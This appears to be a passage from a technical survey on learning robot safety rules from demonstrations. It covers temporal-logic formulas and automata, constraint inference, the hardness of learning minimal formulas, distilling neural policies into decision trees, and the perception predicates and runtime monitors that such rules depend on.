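When a rule combines several independent conditions, a formula can be much smaller than a single automaton. The alarm rule has seven distinct subformulas, and its automaton has three states. A larger version of the rule divides the warehouse into ten zones, each with its own alarm and reset, and requires the robot to stand still until somebody has reset every zone that raised an alarm. Its formula repeats the original one for each zone and has 61 subformulas. A single automaton needs one state for each of the 2¹⁰ possible sets of zones waiting for a reset, plus the Violated state, for a total of 1,025. A set of ten automata with three states each would express the same rule. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (2022) learns sets of this kind and repeats the DISS experiment with them.

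The two notations also make different edits easy:

| Change to the alarm rule | In the formula | In the automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Treat a reset that never comes as a failure | replace W with U | stop accepting traces that end in Halted |
| Let a halted robot move if it is blocking a fire door | replace "¬move" with "¬move or blocking" | change what happens when a robot moves in Halted |
| Add a second alarm zone | copy the formula and join the two with "and" | go from three states to five and redraw the transitions |
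| Keep the robot still for good after a third alarm | add a clause with "and later" nested three times | go from three states to seven to count the alarms |

The automaton shows where an edit takes effect. Anyone who changes a transition out of Halted can see that behaviour in Normal stays the same. In a formula, the effect of an edit depends on the operators around it, and it is easy to replace a letter by accident. But rules are easier to add or remove in a formula, because each clause joined by "and" is a separate requirement.

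That independence disappears when the formula comes from a decision tree, because the same test then appears on several paths. Liang and colleagues learned a tree that sorts signals from a simulated nuclear process into four classes, with 100% accuracy on its 200 examples. The first test, which has a threshold of 0.74, occurs once in the tree but eight times in the four formulas that describe the classes. If an engineer changes the threshold in one formula and overlooks the others, some signals may belong to two classes and others to none. It is safer to edit the tree and have a program regenerate the formulas.

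## What demonstrations can and cannot determine

Recordings of acceptable behaviour never identify a single rule. In the simplified alarm task, each step is an alarm with the robot standing still (*a*), a reset (*r*) or a move (*m*), which gives 81 possible traces of four steps. Ten different demonstrations leave the other 71 undecided. A specification can accept or reject each of those, so 2⁷¹ specifications, about 2.4 × 10²¹, fit the data. They range from one that accepts all 81 traces to one that accepts only the ten recorded. Another thirty different demonstrations would still leave 2⁴¹ specifications, about two trillion.

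When several rules fit the demonstrations, the learner needs another principle to choose among them. Whether the learned rule matches the demonstrators' intent depends on whether that principle suits the demonstrators.

### Learning from acceptable runs alone

In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked what a learner could achieve with unlimited time and data. The learner receives acceptable traces one at a time, and every acceptable trace eventually appears. After each trace it guesses a rule. It succeeds if it eventually settles on a correct guess and never changes it. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every rule in a collection that includes all rules accepting finitely many traces and at least one rule accepting infinitely many.

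The proof uses an opponent who chooses the order of the traces. The opponent repeats trace t₁ until the learner guesses "only t₁", which a successful learner must eventually do because that might be the rule. The opponent then repeats t₂ until the learner guesses "only t₁ and t₂", moves to t₃, and so on through the infinite set. The full sequence contains every trace in the infinite set, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often, so it fails on that set.

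Automata and LTL formulas can express every finite set of finite traces and many infinite ones, so Gold's result applies to both. In *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, Rajarshi Roy and colleagues cite this result and note that a related method for automata does not overcome it. The theorem became famous in the study of language as an argument that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar, though Johnson (2004) observes that views differ about what it shows. It does not rule out learning when the set of possible rules is restricted. For example, there are only finitely many automata with at most ten states, and if the true rule is one of them, a learner that always picks a tightest automaton that fits the traces will eventually find it. This assumes that every acceptable trace eventually appears, but people who work efficiently never show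 most of what they are allowed to do.

Roy and colleagues search for an automaton that accepts all the demonstrations, has at most n states, and is as tight as possible, meaning that no other automaton meeting the first two requirements accepts only a strict subset of its traces. The size limit stops the learner from listing the demonstrations, and the tightness requirement stops it from accepting every trace. The search starts with the one-state automaton that accepts every trace, then repeatedly uses a satisfiability solver to find a strictly tighter one that still meets the first two requirements, until none exists. A similar method finds LTL formulas.

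The result depends heavily on n. Suppose the only demonstrations are *m a r m* and *a a r m m*:

- With n = 1, the automaton accepts everything.
- With n = 2, one possible result accepts exactly the traces that end in a move. Another accepts exactly the traces with an odd number of resets. No two-state automaton that fits is tighter than either of these, and neither rule has anything to do with stopping after an alarm.
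- With n = 3, the true alarm automaton is small enough, but the method cannot return it. Neither recording ends while the robot is waiting for a reset, so an automaton that also rejects such endings fits the data and is tighter. It makes the same mistake as a formula with "until" in place of "weak until".

More recordings would eliminate the rule about odd numbers. They would eliminate the last mistake only if a recording ended while the robot was still waiting, and people who collect demonstrations tend to record finished jobs. Like Neider and Gavran's method, this method returns a single rule even when other rules fit equally well.

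### Avoided opportunities as evidence

A demonstrator who passes up an easy route provides more information than one who merely takes another. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a calculation. It assumes that the learner knows the reward R and that demonstrators choose a run ξ with probability

P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z,

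where Z is the sum of e^R over all possible runs. The exponential form comes from the principle of maximum entropy. As *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) explains, this principle selects the distribution that matches the average features of the expert's runs and is otherwise as random as possible.

A constraint C removes some runs, which shrinks the sum from Z to Z(C) and makes every remaining run more probable. If N independent demonstrations all obey C, their joint probability changes from

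e^(R₁ + … + R_N) / Z^N to e^(R₁ + … + R_N) / Z(C)^N.

The rewards cancel, so the constraint multiplies the likelihood of the demonstrations by

(Z / Z(C))^N = (1 / (1 − p))^N,

where p is the probability that an agent without the constraint would have broken it. A larger p means stronger evidence, which is why the logic-program method of Baert and colleagues picks the avoided step that such an agent would take most often. The derivation is exact only when actions have predictable results.

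Suppose four equally good aisles lead to a loading dock, and ten demonstrators use only three of them. An unconstrained agent would choose each aisle with probability 1/4. Forbidding the fourth aisle raises the probability of each of the others to 1/3, which makes the ten demonstrations (4/3)¹⁰, or about 18, times as likely.

That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if all four aisles were open, ten demonstrators would leave at least one of them unused about 22% of the time, and a learner that looks for unused aisles would find it. Scobee and Sastry also treat all constraints as equally probable before seeing any demonstrations. An engineer who knows that only one aisle in 100 is closed should put the probability that this one is closed at about 15%.

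The likelihood also keeps rising as the learner forbids more. If the learner can combine constraints freely, the highest-likelihood answer always forbids everything that no demonstrator did, which is again the strictest of the 2⁷¹ specifications. Liu and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to penalize the number of constraints. Finding the best combination is intractable, as *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) notes, so Scobee and Sastry add constraints one at a time. They stop when the next one would improve the match between predicted and observed runs by less than a threshold.

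Scobee and Sastry measure the match between their model and the demonstrations by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each new constraint improves it by −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability that an agent obeying the earlier constraints would break the new one. With their threshold of 0.1, the method accepts any constraint that no demonstration breaks but that such an agent would break in more than about 9.5% of runs. This test ignores the number of demonstrations, so after a single run through one aisle, the method would forbid the other three. Scobee and Sastry found that the method inferred more false constraints when it had fewer demonstrations.

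The method was tested on a nine-by-nine grid with 100 simulated demonstrations and on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle in the middle of a room. On the grid, it found several of the true constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom right-hand corner, so hardly any agent would have made that move even without the ban. In the test with people, it found the obstacle but also marked three squares as forbidden where there was no obstacle.

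### Misjudged rewards

The factor of 18 assumes that the four aisles are equally attractive. Suppose the fourth aisle is open but noisy, and people value a route through it 3 points less than the others. They would choose it only 1.6% of the time, and there is an 85% chance that ten people would all avoid it. With the correct reward, forbidding the aisle multiplies the likelihood by only 1.18. A learner whose reward omits the noise still calculates 18 and reports the preference as a safety rule.

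The learner can also make the opposite mistake and miss a real prohibition. If the fourth aisle is closed for safety reasons but the learner wrongly assumes that people dislike it by 3 points, it calculates 1.18 and probably leaves the aisle open.

A penalty and a prohibition can explain the same behaviour, so methods in this field generally assume a known reward and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data, as *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports. Assuming a known reward is harmless in a simulation, where the experimenters wrote the reward, but it is harder to justify for human drivers, because nobody has a formula for how they weigh time against comfort.

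In their test with volunteers, Scobee and Sastry partly solved this by first learning the reward from people who crossed the same room without the obstacle, so that any later change in behaviour pointed to the obstacle. An engineer can do the same only if the hazard can be removed or recordings exist from before it appeared. The learned reward also may not carry over to another machine. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour determines a reward only up to a "potential", an adjustment that depends on the state. Rewards that differ in this way fit the original behaviour equally well, but they can lead to different behaviour once the machine moves differently.

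### Unsafe regions with a guarantee

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, draw a firmer conclusion from avoided opportunities by assuming more about the demonstrators. As in their later work on temporal formulas, a run that is cheaper than the best permitted one must break the unknown constraint. Their method has three steps:

1. Generate many cheaper runs with the same start and goal that the machine could physically carry out.
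2. Divide the space into cells. Mark every cell that a demonstration visited as safe, and require each cheaper run to pass through at least one unsafe cell.
3. Take each remaining cell in turn, suppose that it is safe, and ask a solver whether the requirements can still all hold. If they can't, the cell must be unsafe.

If a run scores better than the demonstration but passes through five unexplored cells, it shows only that at least one of them is unsafe. If it passes through only one, that cell must be unsafe. Chou and colleagues therefore vary only a short section of a demonstration at a time.

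On a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped unsafe region, they counted how many of the 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible unsafe regions remained after each demonstration:

| Demonstrations | Regions that fit the demonstrations | Regions that also explain the cheaper runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last three regions differ in two cells, and no further demonstration can show which region is correct, because every shortcut through one of these cells also passes through the other.

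The method guarantees that the cells it proves unsafe really are unsafe, provided that several assumptions hold:

- Every demonstration obeys the constraint, and the same constraint applies to every task.
- The learner knows the cost of every run, how the machine moves and what its controls can do.
- Each demonstration costs at most a known percentage more than the best permitted run.
- The unsafe region is at least as thick as the machine's longest step. For continuous motion, each cell must instead be entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and the sampled points of a run must include every cell it crosses.

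When the last assumption fails for continuous motion, the guarantee covers only an enlarged version of the unsafe region. In a test with a simulated car, the method marked some safe cells as unsafe.

Even with perfect demonstrations, the method can prove cells unsafe only in the outer layer of an unsafe region, no deeper than the machine's longest step. To prove a deeper cell unsafe, it would need a run whose other cells are all safe, and the machine cannot step that far. The outer layer will usually have gaps as well. When the demonstrations minimize path length, the method learns nothing about cells along a long straight edge, because no shortcut passes through just one of them.

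Human demonstrators are rarely optimal, so for people steering a car in a driving simulator, Chou and colleagues treated only runs at less than 90% of the demonstrated cost as certainly unsafe. Between 90% and 100%, they lowered the probability of being unsafe steadily from 1 to 0. This gives an estimate for each cell, but without the guarantee.

If a learned rule permits a cell that is guaranteed to be unsafe, an auditor can ask why. A shield that blocks only those guaranteed cells is not enough, because it lets the robot into every undecided cell. A cautious engineer would keep the robot to the cells that demonstrators visited until somebody had examined the rest.

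*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) removes the requirement that the learner know in advance how the machine moves. Its method learns a model of the motion from the demonstrations and uses it to generate nearby runs with higher rewards, so no machine has to carry out an unsafe run. The method also applies a condition from optimisation theory. If a small sideways shift would have improved a demonstrated path, something must have prevented the shift, and the edge of the constraint is probably there. In simulated robot tasks, the method recovered constraints better than existing methods that learn from fixed data. The main version still assumes a known reward and demonstrations that no small safe change could improve. It produces a neural network unless someone supplies the form of the rule in advance,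 in which case it fills in the numbers.

### Several tasks instead of one

Systems that learn safety constraints from demonstrations tend to forbid everything that no demonstrator did. Somebody making toast has no reason to open the dishwasher, so a learner that sees only toast being made may forbid opening it. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, counter this tendency by learning constraints that hold across tasks, as a rule against breaking plates does for a kitchen robot. If the demonstrations also include washing up, the learner can see that opening the dishwasher is allowed.

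Demonstrations of several tasks narrow the set of possible constraints, but identifying the constraint exactly takes an unrealistic number of tasks. Kim and colleagues prove that the demonstrations determine the constraint, up to a scaling factor, if there are as many different optimal policies as combinations of state and action. The proof requires that no policy is a mixture of others and that the constraint kept each policy from earning a higher reward. A toy world with ten states and four actions would require 40 such policies. If two constraints differ only in states that no expert visits, no algorithm can determine from the demonstrations which one is correct.

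Kim and colleagues therefore call exact recovery a "red herring on realistic problems" and aim for good behaviour instead. They prove that, with enough rounds of training, their method yields a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and is practically as safe, if the true constraint is among the candidates. This is a strong result for getting a robot to repeat the demonstrated tasks, but it is less useful to somebody who wants to read the constraint, edit it or apply it to a new task, because a wrong constraint can produce the same good behaviour.

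### Rules that depend on the demonstrator's machine

Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. At speed v, it needs v²/2 metres to stop. At 2 metres per second and 1.5 metres from the wall, it has not hit the wall yet but can no longer avoid it. A demonstrator who never hits the wall never gets into such a state. The rules "do not hit the wall" and "do not drive towards the wall when it is less than v²/2 metres away" therefore lead to the same demonstrations.

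A *backward reachable tube* is the set of all states from which failure is unavoidable, including those in which it has already happened. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that, in general, the optimal policies are the same whether the constraint is to avoid the whole tube or only the failures themselves.

They also prove that an ideal constraint learner returns the tube. The learner gives each state a cost equal to the logarithm of a ratio, which is how often an unconstrained agent visits the state divided by how often the expert does. The unconstrained agent occasionally visits every state, but the expert never visits a state in the tube, so the ratio there is infinite and the learner forbids the state. The proof assumes that the expert sometimes visits every state outside the tube. Real demonstrators leave many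 of those states unvisited, so the learner would also forbid harmless states.

Qadri and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated car that had to steer around a circular obstacle, using about 200 demonstrations. One version of the car could change speed and direction quickly and the other could not. They computed the true tube for each car and compared it with the region learned by Kim and colleagues' method. The learned regions resembled the tubes, and the sluggish car's region was larger, although both cars had avoided the same obstacle. The agile car's tube was close to the obstacle. Earlier research often used agile simulated machines, which made it seem that the learner was recovering the obstacle.

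An auditor cannot tell from the formula alone where its numbers come from. In the rule about the wall, the 2 in v²/2 is twice the braking rate of the demonstrator's robot. A robot that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs only 0.5 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, but the rule keeps it 2 metres away. A heavier robot that brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared needs 4 metres. If its shield applies the brakes only when the rule is about to fail, at 2 metres, the robot hits the wall at 1.4 metres per second.

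A robot that learns a new policy under the old rule has an advantage because it can plan for its own brakes. Qadri and colleagues show that such a policy stays out of the failure states but may be too cautious, and that some machines may have no policy that satisfies the rule. This may partly explain why Baert and colleagues' decision-tree rules transferred poorly from one simulated robot to another.

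As a remedy, Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from machines that move differently and forbidding only the states that all the learned constraints forbid. For the robots that brake at 1 and 4 metres per second squared, these are the states in which the distance is less than v²/8. The most agile machine limits how closely this region can match the true failure states. More simply, an engineer who knows the braking rate can write it into the rule as a named quantity and change it for each robot.

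### Hazards that nobody met

A prohibition leaves no evidence in the demonstrations if nobody was tempted to break it, and evidence accumulates slowly if the temptation was weak. Under the likelihood formula, if an unconstrained agent would break a rule in one run out of 1,000, then 100 clean demonstrations multiply the likelihood by only 1.1, and reaching a factor of 20 takes about 3,000. If the hazard was absent during the recordings, for example because nobody spilled any oil that month, that rate is zero and no number of demonstrations helps.

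Learning methods differ in how they treat situations that the demonstrations don't cover. A method that forbids everything unfamiliar will also forbid harmless behaviour, such as queueing in a traffic jam in the motorway example. A method that forbids only tempting behaviour will let the robot drive through the oil. Neither default is always right, and the demonstrations cannot show which one suits a particular unfamiliar situation. That knowledge has to come from another source, such as a hazard analysis.

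### Demonstrators who break the rules

In Scobee and Sastry's method, as in ILCL, a single demonstration that violates the correct constraint rules it out. If 99 demonstrators avoid the fourth aisle and one drives through it, the method does not forbid the aisle.

A model that allows for occasional violations reaches the opposite conclusion. Suppose it compares the explanation that all four aisles are open with the explanation that the fourth is closed but demonstrators use it anyway in 1% of runs. If the fourth aisle is closed, the probability that a run uses it falls from 0.25 to 0.01, and the probability for each other aisle rises from 0.25 to 0.33. One run through the fourth aisle and 99 through the others therefore favour the closure by (0.01/0.25) × (0.33/0.25)⁹⁹, or about 35 billion to one.

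The model cannot distinguish a violation from a legitimate exception in the remaining run. The driver may have been careless, or may have been making way for an ambulance crew. *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (2022) reviews a method for handling mislabelled traces, but the method needs both acceptable and unacceptable traces. If only acceptable traces are available, discarding the unusual ones creates the same problem as with the decision trees, which can discard an emergency stop as if it were a mistake. Methods that allow for uncertain traces address recording errors but do not solve this problem.

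If most demonstrators break a rule, no method can recover it from their behaviour. Recordings from a road where everybody drives 10 km/h over the limit will yield a limit that is 10 km/h too high. Kim and colleagues allow the learned policy to violate constraints as much as the expert does, so its safety also depends on the expert's.

### The difficulty of finding the smallest rule

Many learners look for the smallest rule that fits, which is hard to find even when the data include traces to reject. Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton that separates accepted from rejected traces is *NP-hard*. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth showed in 1993 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time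 method can even guarantee an automaton whose size is within any polynomial factor of the smallest.

Learning formulas is no easier in general. *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (2023) proves its title's claim for full LTL. *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* (2024) traces much of the difficulty to operators that join two subformulas, such as "and" and "until". The problem is NP-complete if a formula may contain any number of these operators, meaning that it is NP-hard but a proposed answer can be checked quickly. Some cases become tractable when the number is limited.

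Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023), in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, examined every combination of "eventually", "always", "next", "and" and "or", without negation or "until". With a fixed set of events, the problem is NP-complete as soon as the language includes one of these pairs:

- "next" with "and"
- "next" with "or"
- "eventually" with "and"
- "always" with "or"

Finding the smallest formula that fits the demonstrations is computationally hard even with only two or three kinds of event. If the language excludes every pair of operators that makes the problem hard, a program can find the smallest formula in polynomial time, but few safety rules can be written in such a language. Even "the robot is always still or the alarm is always off" needs one of these pairs, "always" with "or".

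These theorems concern the worst case, and solvers often succeed on small problems. The simplest method tries all formulas in order of size. Its running time grows in proportion to the number and length of the traces, but exponentially with the size of the formula, which counts every operator and every event. With three kinds of event, Mascle and colleagues' upper bound on the number of formulas of size k is 32^k, which is about 34 million for size 5, 34 billion for size 7 and 10¹⁵ for size 10. A person can still read a rule with ten symbols, so the search can become too slow before the rule becomes unreadable.

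In practice, engineers must either restrict the language and risk excluding the true rule, accept a formula that is larger than necessary and so harder to audit, or use a method without guarantees. The neural-network methods in Neider and Roy's survey do not even guarantee that the formula fits the traces, though a program can check this quickly afterwards. An exact search that finishes without finding a formula of up to size 8 proves that no such formula fits. If the search runs out of time, it proves nothing about the sizes it did not finish, so an engineer who then turns to a faster method will not know whether a shorter formula would have fitted the same traces.

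## Simulation evidence on accuracy, size and the meaning of predicates

Faithfulness to a trained network is much easier to measure than faithfulness to a person's intent. A program can give the network any state, even one that never comes up in practice, and record the action it outputs, but it can't query a demonstrator who is no longer available. Researchers have measured faithfulness to networks mostly in simulators, where it is easy to do many runs.

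### Distilling a network into a tree

*Policy distillation* trains a simple model to imitate a neural network that already does the task well. An engineer could record the network at work and fit a decision tree to its states and actions, but its small mistakes could cascade, as with any copied policy, because no recorded example shows how to recover from them. DAgger, an algorithm that Stéphane Ross and colleagues published in 2011, collects the missing examples:

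1. Run the network and record each state with the action it chose.
2. Fit a tree to the recorded pairs.
3. Run the tree and record the states it reaches.
4. Ask the network what it would have done in each of those states, and add its answers to the data.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose the warehouse robot's network always keeps it in the middle of an aisle. Under the first tree, the robot drifts 0.3 metres to the left, to a position absent from the first recordings. In step 4, the network outputs "steer right" for that position, so the next tree can learn the correction.

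DAgger counts every disagreement equally. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which gives each state s the weight

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a).

Here V(s) is the network's expected total reward from s onwards, Q(s, a) is the expected total if it first takes action a, and the minimum is over all actions. In an empty aisle, the three available actions might have Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 9.8, so the weight is 0.2. When a person steps out from behind a shelf, the values might be 10, 8 and −40, so the weight is 50. VIPER draws its training examples in proportion to these weights, which makes the second state 250 times as likely to appear, so the tree uses its branches for states where a mistake would lose a lot of reward.

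This makes the trees much smaller. On the Atari game Pong, both methods produced trees with a perfect score, but VIPER's had 769 nodes and DAgger's had 7,967. A three-node tree was enough to balance a pole on a cart, but a simulated running robot needed a tree of 9,757 nodes, which is too large for anyone to read. That tree earned a reward of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees still don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. Some networks also can't be represented well by a tree, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that trees distilled from them perform poorly.

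### What agreement and proofs cover

Suppose a robot's state consists of 20 true-or-false predicates, which gives 1,048,576 possible states, and the tree and the network agree on all 10,000 different states that came up in testing. This is good evidence that they will rarely disagree in runs like the test runs. But the tests covered less than 1% of the possible states, and the two could disagree on all the others. The robot may enter those untested states if a sensor breaks or it is used in a new building. It may also reach different states under the network's control than under the tree's, so agreement on the states reached under the tree is weaker evidence about a robot that the network still controls.

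Bastani and colleagues prove that, for the general version of their method, the imitator's expected reward over T steps falls short of the network's by at most T times the average weighted training error, plus a small remainder. This bound applies to an average, so it does not rule out a rare disaster. The proof also requires a kind of learning algorithm that does not exist for decision trees, so VIPER itself is a heuristic without this guarantee.

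A proof about the tree can cover states that no test reached. Bastani and colleagues showed this on a simplified version of Pong, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen must keep the ball in play. The network scored the maximum in 50 test runs, and a tree with 31 nodes also played perfectly. Because the researchers knew the exact rules of the game, they could combine the game and the tree in one formula and use a solver to check whether a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always comes back up within 40 steps.

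The solver found that the tree can lose. If the ball starts near the edge, the paddle swings back and forth and can miss it. Bastani and colleagues traced the fault to a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and added a node at the top that chooses a safer one. The solver then proved in about five seconds that the repaired tree never loses.

The original network did not share this fault, but Bastani and colleagues note that they cannot tell whether it has others. Distillation had introduced an error that ordinary testing missed, and the final proof covers only the repaired tree. That is the proof an engineer needs if the tree replaces the network on the robot. If the tree is only used to explain the network, the proof does not apply to the network unless somebody also shows that the two agree in every relevant state. Showing this means verifying the network, which the tree was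 meant to make unnecessary.

Networks took much longer to verify than trees. For the Atari game, Bastani and colleagues calculated how far a state could change before the policy changed its action. The calculation took under three seconds per state for the tree. For a network, a specialised tool took 12 to 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

A proof about a tree can cover less than its description suggests. For example, the proof that the pole on the cart stays up covers only the first ten steps and uses a simplified, linear model of the motion.

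### Trees, linear rules and small networks compared

Engineers can distil a network into other kinds of model too. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, compared four classes:

- linear policies, which compute a weighted sum of the measurements for each action;
- ordinary decision trees, which test one measurement at a time;
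- oblique trees, whose tests can combine several measurements;
- small neural networks.

They included several sizes of each class except the linear one, for 15 variants in total. They used 16 tasks: eight classic control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games. Altogether they produced about 40,000 policies.

Testing that many policies on people would be impractical, so Kohler and colleagues used two stand-ins for simulatability. They used the time a computer needs to choose one action to represent the effort of working out a single decision by hand, and the program's size in bytes to represent the effort of reading the whole policy. The two can differ greatly. In a balanced tree with 127 tests, each decision takes only seven tests, but understanding everything the tree does requires reading all 127.

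To make the comparison fair, they first translated every policy into plain Python without loops or array operations. Without this step, policies of the same class received almost the same score whatever their size.

No class of policy gave the best trade-off between performance and interpretability on every task. A small neural network did best by both measures on LunarLander, in which a spacecraft has to land gently, while a tree did best on Pong. None of the distilled policies solved Seaquest, an Atari game whose state has 180 measurements to Pong's 20. Trees were usually the quickest to evaluate, but a small network could be shorter than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

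Simplicity did not always reduce performance. On LunarLander, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing reward, and on Pong only reasonably simple policies solved the game. The distilled policies almost always matched the original networks on the classic control problems, but on average they performed worse on the robot tasks and the Atari games.

Kohler and colleagues checked their stand-ins against the conclusions of earlier user studies, but they did not test any readers themselves. One of their own examples shows what the stand-ins can miss. It is a linear policy for a car that has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With x for the car's position and v for its velocity, the program computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

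```
push left:   0.969 x − 30.830 v + 0.575
no push:    −0.205 x + 22.592 v − 0.630
push right: −0.763 x +  8.237 v + 0.054
```

At x = −0.5 and v = 0.03, the scores are −0.83, 0.15 and 0.68, so the car pushes right. At the same position with v = −0.02, they are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. The program is tiny and fast, and anyone with a calculator can predict its next action. But a reader could work out many actions this way without noticing that the policy mostly pushes in the direction the car is already rolling.

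### Formula size as a warning sign

If a system explains each decision with a formula, an unusually long formula might be a sign that something has gone wrong. *Guided by Stars* (Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues, 2025) provides some data on this. Its system, STELLE, classifies recorded signals, such as a person's movements, by measuring how each signal relates to a fixed collection of STL formulas and using a neural network to choose a class from the results. STELLE then prints the formulas that mattered most, for example F[30, 40] (x₁ ≥ 2.156). Its accuracy averaged 0.64 over ten datasets, compared with 0.79 for HIVE-COTE 2.0, a leading method that gives no such explanations.

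Ferfoglia and colleagues counted the symbols in the simplified formulas for three of the datasets, all of them recordings of human movement. For misclassified signals, they generated one formula for the class that STELLE had chosen and another for the correct class:

| Dataset | Correct decisions | Errors: formula for the chosen class | Errors: formula for the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| BasicMotions | 9.1 | 19.0 | 14.3 |
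| ERing | 3.8 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Epilepsy | 9.2 | 9.7 | 34.0 |

The formulas were longer on average when STELLE was wrong, but length would be a poor way to detect errors. In the Epilepsy data, the large increase appears only in formulas for the correct class, which nobody knows while the system is running. Formulas for the class STELLE chose were hardly longer than usual. Lengths also varied widely among correct decisions, with a standard deviation of 9.7 in the Epilepsy data. The evidence may also be very slight, because all the averages for misclassified signals in BasicMotions and Epilepsy are multiples of one third, which suggests that they come from only three signals per dataset.

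STELLE also combines its explanations of individual signals into one formula per class. Each individual explanation separated its signal from every training signal of the other classes, which is a perfect score on the paper's measure. The class formulas covered only 50% of the signals they should have covered in BasicMotions, 67% in ERing and 75% in Epilepsy, where they averaged 102 symbols. An auditor who checked only a handful of individual explanations would therefore get too favourable an impression of the class formula.

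### The detectors behind the predicates

The 769-node Pong tree takes as input positions and speeds that a separate program extracts from the image, and the Atari policies of Kohler and colleagues receive a list of objects. On a real robot, a predicate such as "a pedestrian is ahead" usually depends on a neural network that processes camera images. Even when the formula is short and clear, nobody can read the network that determines whether the predicate is true.

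Suppose a delivery robot must stop whenever a pedestrian is ahead. Let p mean that a pedestrian really is there, and q that the detector reports one. The engineers want

G (p → stop),

but a shield can only enforce

G (q → stop).

The two rules differ whenever p is true and q is false. If the detector misses 2% of pedestrians, the robot will fail to stop for about 20 out of 1,000, unless it stops for some other reason. The chance that it detects 50 pedestrians in a row is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. A monitor that uses the same detector records about 980 pedestrians, the same number of stops and no violations. Model checking does not reveal the failures either, because the robot's software satisfies the second formula.

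The 2% figure also needs an explanation that the formula doesn't provide. Suppose it applies to single images, the camera takes ten per second, and the robot has one second to react. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing someone in all ten images is 0.02¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁷. If the detector consistently misses certain people, such as those in dark clothing at night, the chance is still 2%. Independent errors cause a different problem once the robot has stopped. The chance of at least one miss in ten images is 18%, so a robot that reacts to every image may start moving again while the pedestrian is still in front of it.

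Detector errors can also prevent a program from learning the right rule. If the detector mistakes a poster for a pedestrian and the demonstrator drives past it, the recording seems to violate the correct rule. If each demonstration has a 2% chance of producing such a recording, a set of 100 has an 87% chance of containing at least one. ILCL would then probably discard the correct rule.

Fahim and colleagues' method allows for a limited number of wrong readings per trace. But at an error rate of 2%, a trace with 500 readings contains ten errors on average, and there are more than 10²⁰ ways to correct up to ten readings.

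### Learned predicates

Many recent systems still assume that the predicates are reliable. *STeP* (2026), which uses STL specifications to guide robots controlled by vision-language models, starts from a fixed library of predicates. In *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026), Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues use demonstrations to train a model that predicts which predicates will be true after a proposed movement, such as whether a light will be on. The robot can then follow combinations of instructions that no demonstrator performed. But their method assumes that each state in the training data is already labelled with whether the light is on.

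Other systems use perception models for the labelling. *FVScore* (2026) evaluates videos against temporal formulas and sends each predicate to a suitable tool. Some visual predicates use still frames and others use short segments, while predicates about sound use timestamped events. This makes it easy to add predicates, but the choice of tool becomes part of the rule's meaning. If "a pedestrian crosses" uses only still frames, the trace will omit anyone who crosses between two frames.

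Kapoor and Kapoor (2026) define predicates by example in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*. A neural network converts each observation into a list of numbers, and a predicate is true if that list is close enough to those of chosen reference observations. An engineer can therefore express "looks like this picture" without specifying positions or distances. An auditor can look at the reference pictures but can't see why the network treats another scene as similar, which may be because both scenes contain a pedestrian or because both are dark.

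Kapoor and Kapoor account for a model's errors with *conformal calibration*, which tests the model on examples with known answers and adds a safety margin based on its mistakes. If a distance estimate was off by at most 0.8 metres in 95% of these examples, a monitor could report that someone is more than 2 metres away only when the estimate exceeds 2.8 metres. The 95% guarantee is an average over situations like those in the examples, so the rate could be lower for people in dark clothing, and the guarantee may not hold in a new city.

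*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) extends calibration to whole formulas. A single calibration covers every formula that an engineer can assemble from a set of temporal building blocks fixed in advance. This is useful for rules that people expect to edit, because they don't have to retrain the monitor after each change.

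Two designs were tested on a benchmark with pedestrians at a crossroads. The first estimates only the current predicates and keeps track of their history, and it gave tighter error bounds for formulas about short periods. The second estimates the margins of the temporal building blocks directly from the images, and its bounds were up to four times tighter for formulas about long periods.

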